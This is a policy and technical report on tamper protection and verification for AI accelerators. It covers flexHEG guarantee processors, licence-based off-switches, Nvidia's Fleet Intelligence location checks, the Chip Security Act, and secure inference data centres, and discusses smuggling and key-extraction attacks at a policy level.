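A shield over the computing die would not protect unencrypted weights in the memory stacks beside it. The maker could encrypt the traffic to memory and accept the overhead, or extend the shield across the whole package. Extending the shield would involve the memory makers, and the shield would have to let out heat from the memory stacks too. AMD's product brief describes a Versal product with memory and die in one package, but it is not part of the TR family. A protected version of that product would be a sign that AMD had started on this problem.

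AMD already stacks working dies on top of one another in its MI300 data-centre accelerators, so it is familiar with the bonding. However, Nagata and Miki note that some of the most advanced chips will carry their power wiring on the back. That wiring could obstruct an optical attack, but the shield and its connections would need a new layout.

Cost should be less of an objection for GPUs than for most secure chips. A shield that added $100 to each unit would be too expensive for a payment card, but that is only 0.3% of the price of a $30,000 GPU. Manufacturing losses could matter more. If bonding ruined one good GPU in 50, the maker would lose an average of $600 in sales for each GPU it tried to bond, six times the assumed cost of the shield.

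A cheaper option is to shield only a small security die that contains the root of trust. This would make the attestation key much harder to steal, but would leave the weights and the main computing circuits exposed. An attacker might also try to alter the connection between the security die and the rest of the chip.

### Why AMD's server chips are different

Versal TR doesn't change AMD's EPYC server CPUs, whose threat model still excludes physical attacks. These CPUs are becoming more important for AI. In November 2026, AMD announced that EPYC processors host Google's TPU 8tx, the first cloud TPU system with confidential computing enforced by hardware. Nvidia's accelerators already offered this protection. Google's system keeps prompts and weights encrypted in the CPU's memory and on the way to the TPU, but it relies on a CPU that AMD doesn't promise to protect from physical probing.

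AMD does plan for such a person with another Versal family. At the Hot Chips conference in 2026, it presented a threat model for robots and similar machines that use those chips. The model includes tapped memory wires and swapped accelerator cards, according to ServeTheHome, and the defences include memory encryption with counters that change over time. AMD's refusal to cover the same attacks on EPYC is therefore specific to that product line, probably because a server's much larger memory is harder to protect and because cloud companies already guard their buildings.

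AMD's *Design Security* page defines anti-tamper protection as guarding customers' intellectual property against cloning and reverse engineering. A drone maker, for example, may worry that an enemy will recover a crashed drone and copy its software. The maker pays for the protection, benefits from it, and chooses the keys and security settings. An export-control agency could not leave those choices to the buyer, so a GPU designed for export control would need keys and settings that its owner can't change.

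## The flexHEG proposal: a monitored accelerator inside a secure enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) is a proposal for AI accelerators that can prove how their owner has used them and, if required, block uses that break agreed rules. It is meant for parties who distrust each other, such as rival governments. David "davidad" Dalrymple of the British research agency ARIA developed the original idea. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes its two main parts, a guarantee processor that monitors the accelerator and a secure enclosure around both.

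### The guarantee processor and the interlock

The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer beside the accelerator. It checks the accelerator's work against a rule and signs a certificate stating the result. For example, a certificate could confirm that a developer trained a model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, without revealing the exact number, the training data or the model's design. Nvidia's attestation covers a GPU's firmware and settings but not what the GPU has computed.

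An accelerator has tens of billions of transistors and a secret design, so a foreign government can't easily inspect it. A guarantee processor can be much simpler, and its designers can publish everything about it. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers, so that two can outvote a third whose output differs.

The processor needs information that the owner can't falsify. It gets this from an interlock, a component that all data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through. The interlock can read, encrypt or stop this traffic without relying on the accelerator's internal circuits. An interlock closer to the die can monitor more traffic but has to be faster. An H100's PCIe connection, which leads to the wider network, carries 128 gigabytes per second, about one-seventh as much as NVLink and far less than the memory connection.

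Petrie and Aarne favour putting the interlock in the network card. Many network cards already encrypt traffic, and a data centre can replace one company's card with another's. Amazon already uses its own Nitro cards as a security boundary between customers. But a network card handles only the traffic between servers or racks, so the 72 GPUs in an NVL72 rack could exchange data over NVLink without it passing through the card. The card could read the GPUs' memory directly, but a skilled attacker might falsify what it reads.

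The guarantee processor would check the accelerator's work by recomputing a random sample of its operations. Petrie and Aarne want the processor to match one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell GPU, which would let it recompute about 0.5% of the operations. If an owner misreported 1% of operations, the chance of missing every false one among 100,000 operations would be (1 − 0.01/192)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.5%. At their rough estimate of ten large operations per second, 100,000 operations would take less than three hours. The method fails if the owner can predict which operations the processor will check or can feed it false data.

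### Counting the computation behind a model

A limit on training computation shows how the parts work together. An owner could evade a limit on each chip by dividing the work among thousands of them, so the interlocks have to keep a shared count:

1. Each accelerator restarts with empty memory, and its interlock sets its count to zero.
2. When an accelerator sends out a result, its interlock attaches a log with a separate count for every accelerator that contributed.
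3. The receiving interlock adds these entries to its own log and keeps the higher figure where it already has one.
4. When the finished model leaves the cluster, the sum of the entries is the total.

Separate entries for each accelerator prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, A would add B's 3,000, which already includes A's 2,000, to its own total and report 5,000 instead of 3,000. A log for a million accelerators would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data they normally exchange.

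An owner could still stop training just below the limit, export the partly trained model and bring it back disguised as training data. Petrie and Aarne would therefore require an auditor to approve incoming data, or delay its entry. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, training a model with 10²⁷ operations would take ten runs and more than two years of waiting.

Enforcing more sophisticated rules, such as a ban on certain training methods, requires a record of the calculations themselves. Petrie and Aarne estimate that 100,000 accelerators would produce a gigabyte of these records every second, so the guarantee processors would have to share the analysis. They consider this the most valuable part of the research, but say it needs significant work before anyone can deploy it.

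### Who can change the rules

A guarantee processor accepts new rules only if at least *k* of *n* named parties sign them. If the device requires five of seven signatures, any three parties can block a rule by refusing to sign. Small adjustments could require fewer signatures than a full firmware replacement.

An owner might not install an unwelcome update. To prevent this, the accelerator could require a new licence every three months or so, and each licence would specify the oldest firmware version it accepts. But if a licence needs the same five signatures, any three signatories can stop every accelerator by refusing to renew.

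*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a permanent fallback to limit this power. The owner could always return to a basic set of rules, which might restrict only how many accelerators can work together. But if someone found a security flaw in the fallback version, the signatories couldn't force owners to stop using it.

### What fails if the enclosure fails

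All these checks assume nobody has altered the hardware. An attacker who opened the enclosure undetected could bypass the interlock with wires, reset the operation count or interfere with the clock that times the licences. They could also copy the guarantee processor's signing key and issue certificates for work it never monitored. The signatures would be valid, as they were on the forged reports in the TEE.fail attack.

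One breach could affect a whole cluster because each device, for speed, encrypts its outgoing data with a single key that it shares with every recipient. An attacker who compromised one recipient could impersonate the devices that send to it and read everything they send to the group. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of their past messages with a private key, which would expose an impostor but wouldn't stop the attacker from reading the data.

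The operation count is also vulnerable. A compromised device could receive a model that 10,000 accelerators had trained, replace its log with one showing almost no computation, and send the model out. A large violation would then require altering only one device, which random inspections would probably miss. Auditors could catch this by comparing the new log with those of the devices that sent the model, but only if they had access to those logs.

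### Four ways to add it to an accelerator

Petrie and Aarne compare four routes, and the most secure is also the slowest.

| Route | What changes | Security | Dependence on chip makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | A program in the CPU's TEE records the work | Weakest, because the owner can run other software and physical attacks can defeat the TEE | Low |
| Firmware | Processors already in the accelerator check the rules | Better, but an attacker might bypass the signature check with a voltage glitch | High, because the component's maker has to sign the firmware |
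| Retrofitted hardware | A third party adds a guarantee processor and an enclosure | Potentially strong and easier to audit, but an attacker may be able to separate the processor from the accelerator | Moderate, because operators and some makers have to help with integration |
| Integrated hardware | The maker builds the guarantee processor into the chip or board | Strongest, with the best access to data | Very high, and the maker can't add it to existing accelerators |

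Software can provide evidence about the work an owner chooses to record, but it can't stop the owner from doing other work without the software. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were developing this kind of record-keeping in April 2025. Petrie and Aarne recommend retrofitted hardware for a third-party project, partly because they estimate that integrated hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other accelerators in frontier AI development.

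### What the roadmap would take

Petrie and Aarne's roadmap outlines a third-party effort costing $10 million to $100 million. The effort would produce a tamper-evident enclosure, a guarantee processor for network cards, and software to record and check the work.

| Project | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
| Adapt existing tamper-evidence methods to AI accelerators | 2–10 |
| Study existing network cards | 2–4 |
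| Design an open-source guarantee processor block | 10–40 |
| Record and verify the accelerators' calculations | About 24 |
| Check those records against rules automatically | 14 or more |

These add up to between 52 and 92 person-years, or somewhat more. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, the labour would cost about $16 million to $28 million, leaving much of the upper budget for making and testing chips and paying experts to attack them.

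The enclosure needs the least labour because it would adapt existing seals, locks and cameras. Petrie and Aarne want a version that data centres could use within one to three years. This version would only reveal tampering. They suggest a separate project for an enclosure that could withstand tampering by a government that openly breaks an agreement.

### How the plan compares with the outcome

The proposal's first public schedule was much faster. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) aimed to produce prototypes by the end of 2025 and to bring every component to at least level 7 on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 for basic principles to 9 for a proven system. The components were then at levels 2 to 6. The memo also required that nobody have a technically viable way around the checks, even through highly sophisticated physical tampering.

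The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) relaxed these goals slightly. It invited proposals for prototypes that would reach level 6 or 7 within 12 months, and said physical attacks by governments had to be unattractively expensive rather than impossible.

The fund then recommended $4.1 million in grants, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024). Earendil was to receive $1.34 million for two projects, the engineering company Amodo Design $1.23 million, and TamperSec $461,000. Universities and research institutes were to share the remaining $1.07 million. The total was less than half the lowest budget in the roadmap that Petrie and Aarne published the following April.

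The 2024 report by Petrie and colleagues describes work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000, far below the price of a data-centre GPU. Its developers didn't intend it to meet all the security requirements. By April 2025, a prototype could monitor an accelerator's power use in detail. A team listed in the PL Network directory reports demonstrating prototypes at the AI Security Forum, a series of events on protecting AI systems. None of this is evidence of a complete system at level 7.

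A later essay, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, says there are no active flexHEG projects and that progress appears to have stalled. It attributes this to high funding needs and weak incentives to adopt technology that may earn little revenue. In December 2026 this is probably still true of the complete system, but work on the parts continues. The essay mentions TamperSec's and Earendil's work on physical protection, and Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* covers chip licences and ways to verify workloads. In April 2026, Ansari still listed flexHEG-based claims among the mechanisms that require research and development.

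A proposal that one of the flexHEG authors wrote for IFP, a US think tank, calls for about $30 million over three years to reach level 5 or 6, after which industry would turn the prototype into a product. That is more than seven times the original grants and about three times as long as the fund allowed, for a less mature result. This suggests that the expected cost and duration of the work have risen sharply.

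Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, so that it could go into the data centres that companies plan to build by 2030. They estimated that deployment could follow within two to four years if integration was easy, which made 2027 optimistic even with full funding. Without a complete prototype at the end of 2026, developers will almost certainly miss the 2027 target.

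### Thousands of locks instead of one enclosure

James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes licence-checking security blocks that could disable an accelerator without relying on a single barrier. Each block controls a simple but essential task, such as adding numbers or routing data, and has an allowance of zero operations when the chip is switched on. A valid licence increases the allowance, each operation reduces it by one, and the block stops working when it reaches zero. In the main design, the blocks store only a public key for checking licences, so an attacker who reads the key still can't issue licences.

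To use a chip without a licence, an attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. If each bypass had a 99.9% chance of success and a single failure ruined the chip, the chance of bypassing 5,000 blocks would be 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The attacker would also have to repeat the work on every chip.

This calculation assumes that the blocks fail independently, but a stolen licensing key or a flaw in a shared design could defeat all of them at once. Petrie therefore suggests dividing control of the key among several parties, using different keys for different batches of chips, and mixing several kinds of block. Some blocks would compare parts of a long secret with the licensing authority's copy instead of using cryptography.

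The off-switch could disable a stolen accelerator without an enclosure, but it could not verify a training run or protect a model's weights, because it controls only whether the chip runs. Petrie leaves licences for particular workloads and a record of the chip's activity to future work. The design also depends entirely on chip makers, who would have to add the blocks before manufacturing.

### Cost, surveillance and backdoors

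Cost is hard to judge without a finished enclosure. Petrie and colleagues argued in 2024 that the guarantee processor would be cheap compared with an accelerator, and saw no major reason for the enclosure to be expensive. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives an example in which the security overhead might rise from 5% to 10% if rival groups of countries each supplied their own version of every security part. A 10% overhead is twice what Petrie and Aarne guess developers would accept to satisfy regulations, so it would probably need strong political support.

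Owners may also fear that a governance device will spy on them. In the 2024 report's design, the device would send nothing without the owner's permission, owners could compile updates themselves from public code, and the system could work without an internet connection. But Petrie and Aarne also describe an optional version in which devices must get an outside authority's permission before forming a cluster. That authority would learn how the owner had arranged its accelerators, so the owner's privacy depends on which version the parties choose.

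The most difficult objection is that the system could contain hidden flaws, because the governments that help design it may later want to defeat it. Aarne and Petrie point to speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They propose publishing the designs, requiring the designers to justify every choice, and comparing random samples of finished chips with the plans.

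This works better for the guarantee processor than for the enclosure. Engineers can prove mathematically that some software and circuits behave as intended, but they have no equivalent proof for a physical barrier. Publishing a barrier's design may also help attackers. For this reason, the Survival and Flourishing Fund allowed exceptions for tamper-evident parts, though it normally required grantees to release their work openly.

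Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one enclosure inside another, with a different group of countries making each, so that an attacker would need to know the flaws in both. Alternatively, each group could make the enclosures for the other group's accelerators, which would give it a strong reason to make them hard to open. The groups would not make each other's guarantee processors, because a hidden flaw in one could let its maker restrict the other group's chips.

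## Export controls and location checks as a source of demand

Nobody has to buy flexHEG hardware until governments agree on rules for it. Export controls already exist and are difficult to enforce, so they could create demand sooner. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia and ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller. The smuggler installed the chips in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China.

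So far, the US government and Nvidia have responded mainly with licences, customer checks and software that reports where a chip is. This software can run on accelerators already in use and needs no seals or sensors. But its reports are only as reliable as the hardware that produces them, which could eventually give governments a reason to ask for physical protection.

### How a delay limits distance

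A location check can use the time a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.

The chip can't prepare its answer in advance because it doesn't know the number. Its greatest possible distance from the server is

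*d* = *v*(*t* − *p*) / 2,

where *t* is the round-trip time, *p* the time the chip needs to sign, and *v* the speed of the signal. Suppose the reply takes 10 milliseconds and the signing time is negligible. Light travels 3,000 km in a vacuum in that time, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km.

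The limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum is safer, because a determined owner could send the messages by radio for much of the way. The chip is usually closer than either limit, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays.

Delays can only make a chip seem farther away, so an owner can't make a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Singapore by relaying its messages. The Chinese island province of Hainan is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, and light needs about 13 milliseconds to get there and back. A reply to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip might be in China or just have a poor connection.

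The check is harder near a border. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, so a server there would need an answer within about 1 millisecond to rule out China. If a chip takes 20 milliseconds to sign its answer and the server doesn't subtract this time, the chip could be 3,000 km farther away and still pass. Subtracting it is safe only if the key stays in the chip, because a faster processor with a stolen key could sign sooner and answer from farther away.

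CNAS considered country-level checks ready to implement in 2024, but warned that commercial hardware would need much stronger protection against well-resourced attackers who possess the chip.

### What the check cannot see

A chip that is switched off or disconnected sends no reply. It could be in a warehouse, broken, or on its way to China, so location checks need a limit on how long a chip may go without replying before an inspector looks for it. Inspectors would also need to see the broken chips. In the earlier example of a fleet with 5,000 GPU failures a year, a smuggler who reported 100 stolen chips as broken would raise the number of reported failures by only 2%.

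Location also doesn't reveal who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent a GPU in Malaysia over the internet, and the GPU will pass every location check because it hasn't moved.

The most serious weakness is that a valid reply shows the location of the key, which may no longer be in the chip. A smuggler who extracted the key could leave it in a cheap computer at the approved site and run the GPU in China. However, this is harder than stealing a key to forge a single attestation. Each GPU has its own key, so the smuggler of 2,400 chips would need 2,400 extractions. Each GPU would also have to work afterwards, which rules out laboratory methods that destroy the chip.

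Moderate tamper resistance might therefore be enough to deter commercial smuggling. For example, if a smuggled GPU earned an extra $10,000, having to spend more than that to extract its key would remove the profit. A flaw that let attackers copy keys with software alone would undo this protection, because the cost per chip would fall almost to zero.

### From optional software to a condition for foreign clouds

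In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional monitoring software, later named Fleet Intelligence, that customers would install themselves. It tracks the temperature, power use and errors of a customer's GPUs but cannot change how they run. Nvidia said its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

The software could also help find smuggled chips. An Nvidia official said the software would estimate a GPU's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* compares the accuracy to an IP address lookup, which is often enough to identify a country. But Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that an optional service is a weak control on smuggling because operators can decline it.

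The service reached general release in 2026, free of charge. Its integrity check uses the same attestation service as Nvidia's confidential computing and runs daily or on demand. Nvidia supports this check only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. An H100 or H200 can appear in the inventory, but the service does not verify it cryptographically. Nvidia says GPUs that pass have an "untampered" configuration, but this refers to firmware and settings, not the physical case.

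Nvidia's public documentation gives less detail about location. According to its *Usage* guide, an operator can type in a label for the "compute zone", the site where a machine is supposed to be. The release notes for *Fleet Intelligence* list a location field without explaining how the service fills it in. They also describe inventory reports that Nvidia digitally signs. The signature proves that Nvidia issued the report and that nobody has changed it since, but the location is only as reliable as the data Nvidia received.

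On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The companies will verify the identity and location of their GPUs with it for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency. At the time, the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia sells millions of accelerators a year, so most of its installed GPUs were probably not yet covered.

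The announcement also covers visits to customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* presents these inspections as part of the new measures, but Nvidia says it will "continue" them. TechRadar also reports that Nvidia has not disclosed penalties or enforcement procedures. Penalties and enforcement matter because an operator can disconnect a machine from the service with a single command, and the software can't stop the GPU from working.

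The inspection visits are the part of the programme closest to physical tamper protection, because an inspector who already comes to count GPUs could also check seals at little extra cost. Nvidia has not announced plans to fit seals.

Customers may accept Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software if it helps them get chips. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a base in Malaysia, told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the company would adopt it if that helped customers win approval. This is evidence that access to a restricted market can change what buyers will install. It is weak evidence that they would also pay for a sealed enclosure, since Fleet Intelligence is free.

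### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The bill also addresses tampering, mostly by requiring exporters to report it. As introduced, the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) would require licensed exporters to tell BIS if they have credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has gone to the wrong user, or has "been subjected to tampering or an attempt at tampering", including attempts to disable or spoof the location check.

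An exporter can report only the tampering it knows about. The reporting duty doesn't require seals or sensors, and installing them might give an exporter more incidents to report.

The bill's original version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification, according to PolicyRisk. An August 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee (2025) extended this to a year and specified technology that was "feasible and appropriate" when the law took effect. That wording favours software that works on existing GPUs. A shield like the one on AMD's Versal TR, which is not yet in production, would have difficulty meeting that test in 2026.

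The original bill could lead to requirements for physical protection in a second stage. Within a year, the Commerce Department would have to study whether chips need further security mechanisms. According to PolicyRisk, the study would consider tamper resistance, reliability, effects on performance, and the cost of defeating the protections at scale. The department could then require some of these mechanisms or decide that none were worth adding.

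The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The committee replaced the original text with a substitute, as The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* reports, so details of the 2025 version may no longer apply.

By November, the Senate had included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). The last lawmaker whose approval was needed for the final package agreed on 3 December (The Business Times, *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*). Congress still has to pass the package and the president to sign it.

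Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the measure would have the Commerce Department require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". An exporter might be able to comply without changing the chip. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists site inspections and sworn company statements as acceptable alternatives to signals from the chip. It adds that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found signals to be the cheapest option. Exporters that choose the cheapest method will therefore probably buy software.

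### Backdoors, kill switches and the case for checking

Supporters argue that the United States can't sell advanced chips safely without knowing where they end up. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said exporters need confidence that the chips won't reach the Chinese military (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Support grew in November 2026 amid scrutiny of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia under US criminal investigation over alleged chip smuggling. Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

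The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called the requirements new, unproven and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Fleet Intelligence now makes it hard to argue that tracking GPUs is technically infeasible, but it has not been proven to work against a deceptive owner.

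Nvidia also objects more generally to hidden access and remote shutdown. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the company's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware.", and replies that the bill calls for none of these. It cites a clause that bars anyone from interpreting the bill as requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.

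If that clause becomes law, it will also affect which tamper protections the Commerce Department can require under the Act. A device that permanently disables itself when opened clearly hinders its own functionality, so the department would have difficulty requiring one. It is less clear whether erasing an attestation key hinders functionality, because the chip could still compute. Seals that only reveal tampering would fit the clause most easily. The Act could therefore lead to tamper-evident accelerators, but probably not to ones that disable themselves.

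China's main cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could give the United States a way into secure systems, according to TRT World. Nvidia says they could not, but foreign customers can check this only to a limited extent. Nvidia has published the code of the Fleet Intelligence program that runs on the server, so customers can see what that program sends, but much of the firmware inside the GPU is secret.

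The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the proposal to the Clipper chip, a US encryption device from the 1990s with built-in government access. An AT&T researcher revealed a major flaw in the chip in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used it. The comparison is imperfect because a delay check needs a signature and a clock but no access to the user's data. The risk is greater if the same software also collects detailed information about the machine, or if a later rule adds remote control.

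A physical seal avoids much of this argument because it sends no data and accepts no commands. But inspectors have to enter the building to check it, and a foreign government may object to that more strongly than to a short message from a chip. The location check is more convenient for both sides, which is another reason software has come first.

### Recognising a GPU without its key

Someone with a stolen key can pass a location check without having the chip, so researchers have looked for ways to identify the chip itself. These methods, like physically unclonable functions, rely on random manufacturing variation, which slightly changes each chip's speed, power use and errors. IEEE Spectrum has described a study that used this variation to tell individual H200 GPUs apart, although Nvidia did not design the H200 for this purpose.

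A fingerprint could help an inspector match a GPU to its factory record, even if someone had changed its serial number or removed its key. It would have to tolerate changes in temperature, voltage and age without confusing one chip with another. The acceptable error rate depends on how the inspector uses it. One false match per million comparisons is very good for checking whether a GPU is the one its owner says it is. But at that rate, comparing an unknown GPU with records of a million others would produce one false match on average.

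Remote fingerprinting is harder because the owner controls the computer that sends the measurements. An owner might record a GPU's behaviour before smuggling it, then replay the recording or build a program that imitates the GPU. The fingerprint also wouldn't show that someone had opened the package, unless opening it changed the characteristics being measured.

Another approach tests whether a real GPU is present at all. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, start from the observation that commercial GPUs have no tamper-evident way to record their use, and that someone who controls the server can reset or forge the counters. They propose sending the GPU a fresh task and checking both the answer and the time it takes. They test four kinds of task:

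- Searching for an input that meets a random target, which needs many calculations in parallel.
- Repeating a calculation whose steps must happen in order, which shows continuous work.
- Multiplying large matrices, which is fast on the circuits that GPUs use for AI.
- Reading data in a pattern that becomes slow if the data isn't in the GPU's own memory.

Such a task would make a stolen key less useful. The cheap computer that the smuggler left in Malaysia could sign a random number, but it couldn't multiply the matrices in time. One real GPU might still pass the test for hundreds of missing ones if the server tested them one at a time. To prevent this, the server would have to test all the GPUs at once, which would interrupt the customer's work and use extra power.

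Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as indicators of use rather than proof. A smuggler could also leave older or legally purchased GPUs at the site to respond to the tests. These methods make deception more expensive and could help inspectors choose which data centres to visit first, but they don't replace a protected key.

### Whether any rule requires physical protection

The newest US rule relies on licences and paperwork. On 15 November 2026, BIS (2026) announced controls on remote access to advanced chips through data centres in other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November and also requires licences for many exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

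An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide companies based in China, or in certain other places, with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 2,000 × 8 = 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must also keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. These requirements close part of the gap that location checks leave, but they rely on documents rather than hardware.

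| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirement | Physical tamper protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS remote-access rule | In force | Licences and customer records | Not among the main requirements |
| Nvidia's policy for foreign neoclouds | Announced | Fleet Intelligence | No seals or sensors announced |
| Chip Security Act | In the final defence package but not yet law | Location tracking or inventory monitoring | A possible subject of a later study |
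| Foster's next bill | Planned for 2027 | A licence that each advanced chip must verify | No requirement announced |

None of these measures is known to require a tamper-evident or tamper-responsive accelerator. Draft rules from March 2026 came somewhat closer, because buyers of 200,000 or more of Nvidia's GB300-class chips could have faced on-site inspections, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*. Inspections on that scale would make seals more useful, but the reported plan did not include any seals.

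Foster's proposal could create stronger demand because it would give owners a new reason to attack the chip. An owner would gain from breaking a licence check wherever the chip is, but gains from breaking a location check only if the chip is somewhere it shouldn't be. A chip maker would then need to protect the licence circuits as well as the identity key, perhaps by spreading those circuits through the die as in Petrie's off-switch design.

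Governments could also reward chip makers for tamper protection instead of requiring it. In October 2023, BIS asked for ideas on hardware that could limit the training of large AI models, and suggested that chips with such features might be exempt from some controls. CNAS recommends defining the qualifying features in advance, so that chip makers know which ones would protect them from new restrictions. That would give Nvidia or AMD a commercial reason to build tamper protection, because they could sell a more secure chip in places where they could not sell an ordinary one.

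If the Chip Security Act passes in December 2026 and keeps its one-year study, the Commerce Department would finish the study around the end of 2027. AMD's first Versal TR samples should be out by then, so officials might have a real example of on-chip tamper sensors. Proof that smugglers were using extracted keys to fake locations would probably influence them more. Until then, exporters can meet the demand for location data with software that costs almost nothing to add.

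## Guarded data centres as an alternative to tamper-proof chips

An accelerator that never leaves a well-guarded room needs less built-in protection. Guards can control who reaches it, the network can limit what data leaves the building, and inspectors can check the wiring. Defenders then only have to notice a break-in and react before the intruder can use what they took. The forum post *Anti Tempering in a data center you control provides very different tradeoffs* argues that this is much easier than preventing the break-in, if getting caught has serious consequences.

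### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites for running trained models, with enough security to keep out the most advanced state attackers. This is Security Level 5, the top of a five-level scale that RAND (2024) introduced for AI developers. The design has four main elements:

- Strict partitioning divides the system into separate zones. An attacker who takes over the machines that receive users' requests, for example, doesn't automatically reach the weights.
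- Data diodes connect the zones with links that carry data in only one direction. A simple optical diode has a laser but no light detector at one end, and a detector but no laser at the other, so no software attack can reverse it.
- Formal methods provide mathematical proof that critical components, including the rules for passing data between zones, work as specified. The designers keep these components minimal, because such proofs are feasible for a simple circuit but not for a whole GPU.
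- Restricted physical access keeps most people away from the machines.

None of these measures requires a tamper-responsive accelerator. But a model has to send its answers out of the data centre, and an attacker could try to hide pieces of the weights in them. Limiting outgoing bandwidth slows this down. At 1 megabit per second, sending a terabyte of weights would take about three months, even if the link carried nothing else.

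The software is also fixed, which would be awkward for a company that updates its products every week and serves millions of people over the internet. RAND therefore recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The centres run only inference, so a developer would have to protect the weights elsewhere during training.

RAND says such centres can be built today with proven technologies. In 2024, it said some measures against the most capable states were not yet feasible, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warned that protecting weights from those states could take many years. RAND's new claim is easier to defend because it concerns a narrow kind of site with severe operating limits. But RAND also calls for detailed design and prototyping, so its evidence shows that the parts exist, not that a complete centre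 has withstood an attack.

The owner of such a centre still has to trust its guards, its staff and the suppliers of its hardware. A foreign government that wanted to know what the models were doing would have to trust the owner as well.

### Checking a data centre whose owner is the suspect

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, tries to remove the need to trust the owner. It imagines two rival states with an agreement on AI. One owns a data centre, and the other wants evidence that the owner is following the rules without learning its secrets. The system would work with existing accelerators:

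1. Inspectors confirm that a group of AI servers can communicate with the outside only through known cables.
2. A network tap, a small device on each cable, computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the data passing through. The inspecting state receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
3. The inspecting state later picks some of the hashes at random. The owner has to supply the matching data to an isolated group of computers in the same building, and can't substitute other data because its hash would be different.
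4. The owner, the inspecting state and a third party each supply at least one of these computers. The computers rerun the work and check it against the rules.
5. If the computers agree, they release a short result that both states can see.

The accelerators need no modification, because the check compares what went into the servers with what came out. An owner who altered a GPU could still do secret work on it, but would have to get the results past the taps.

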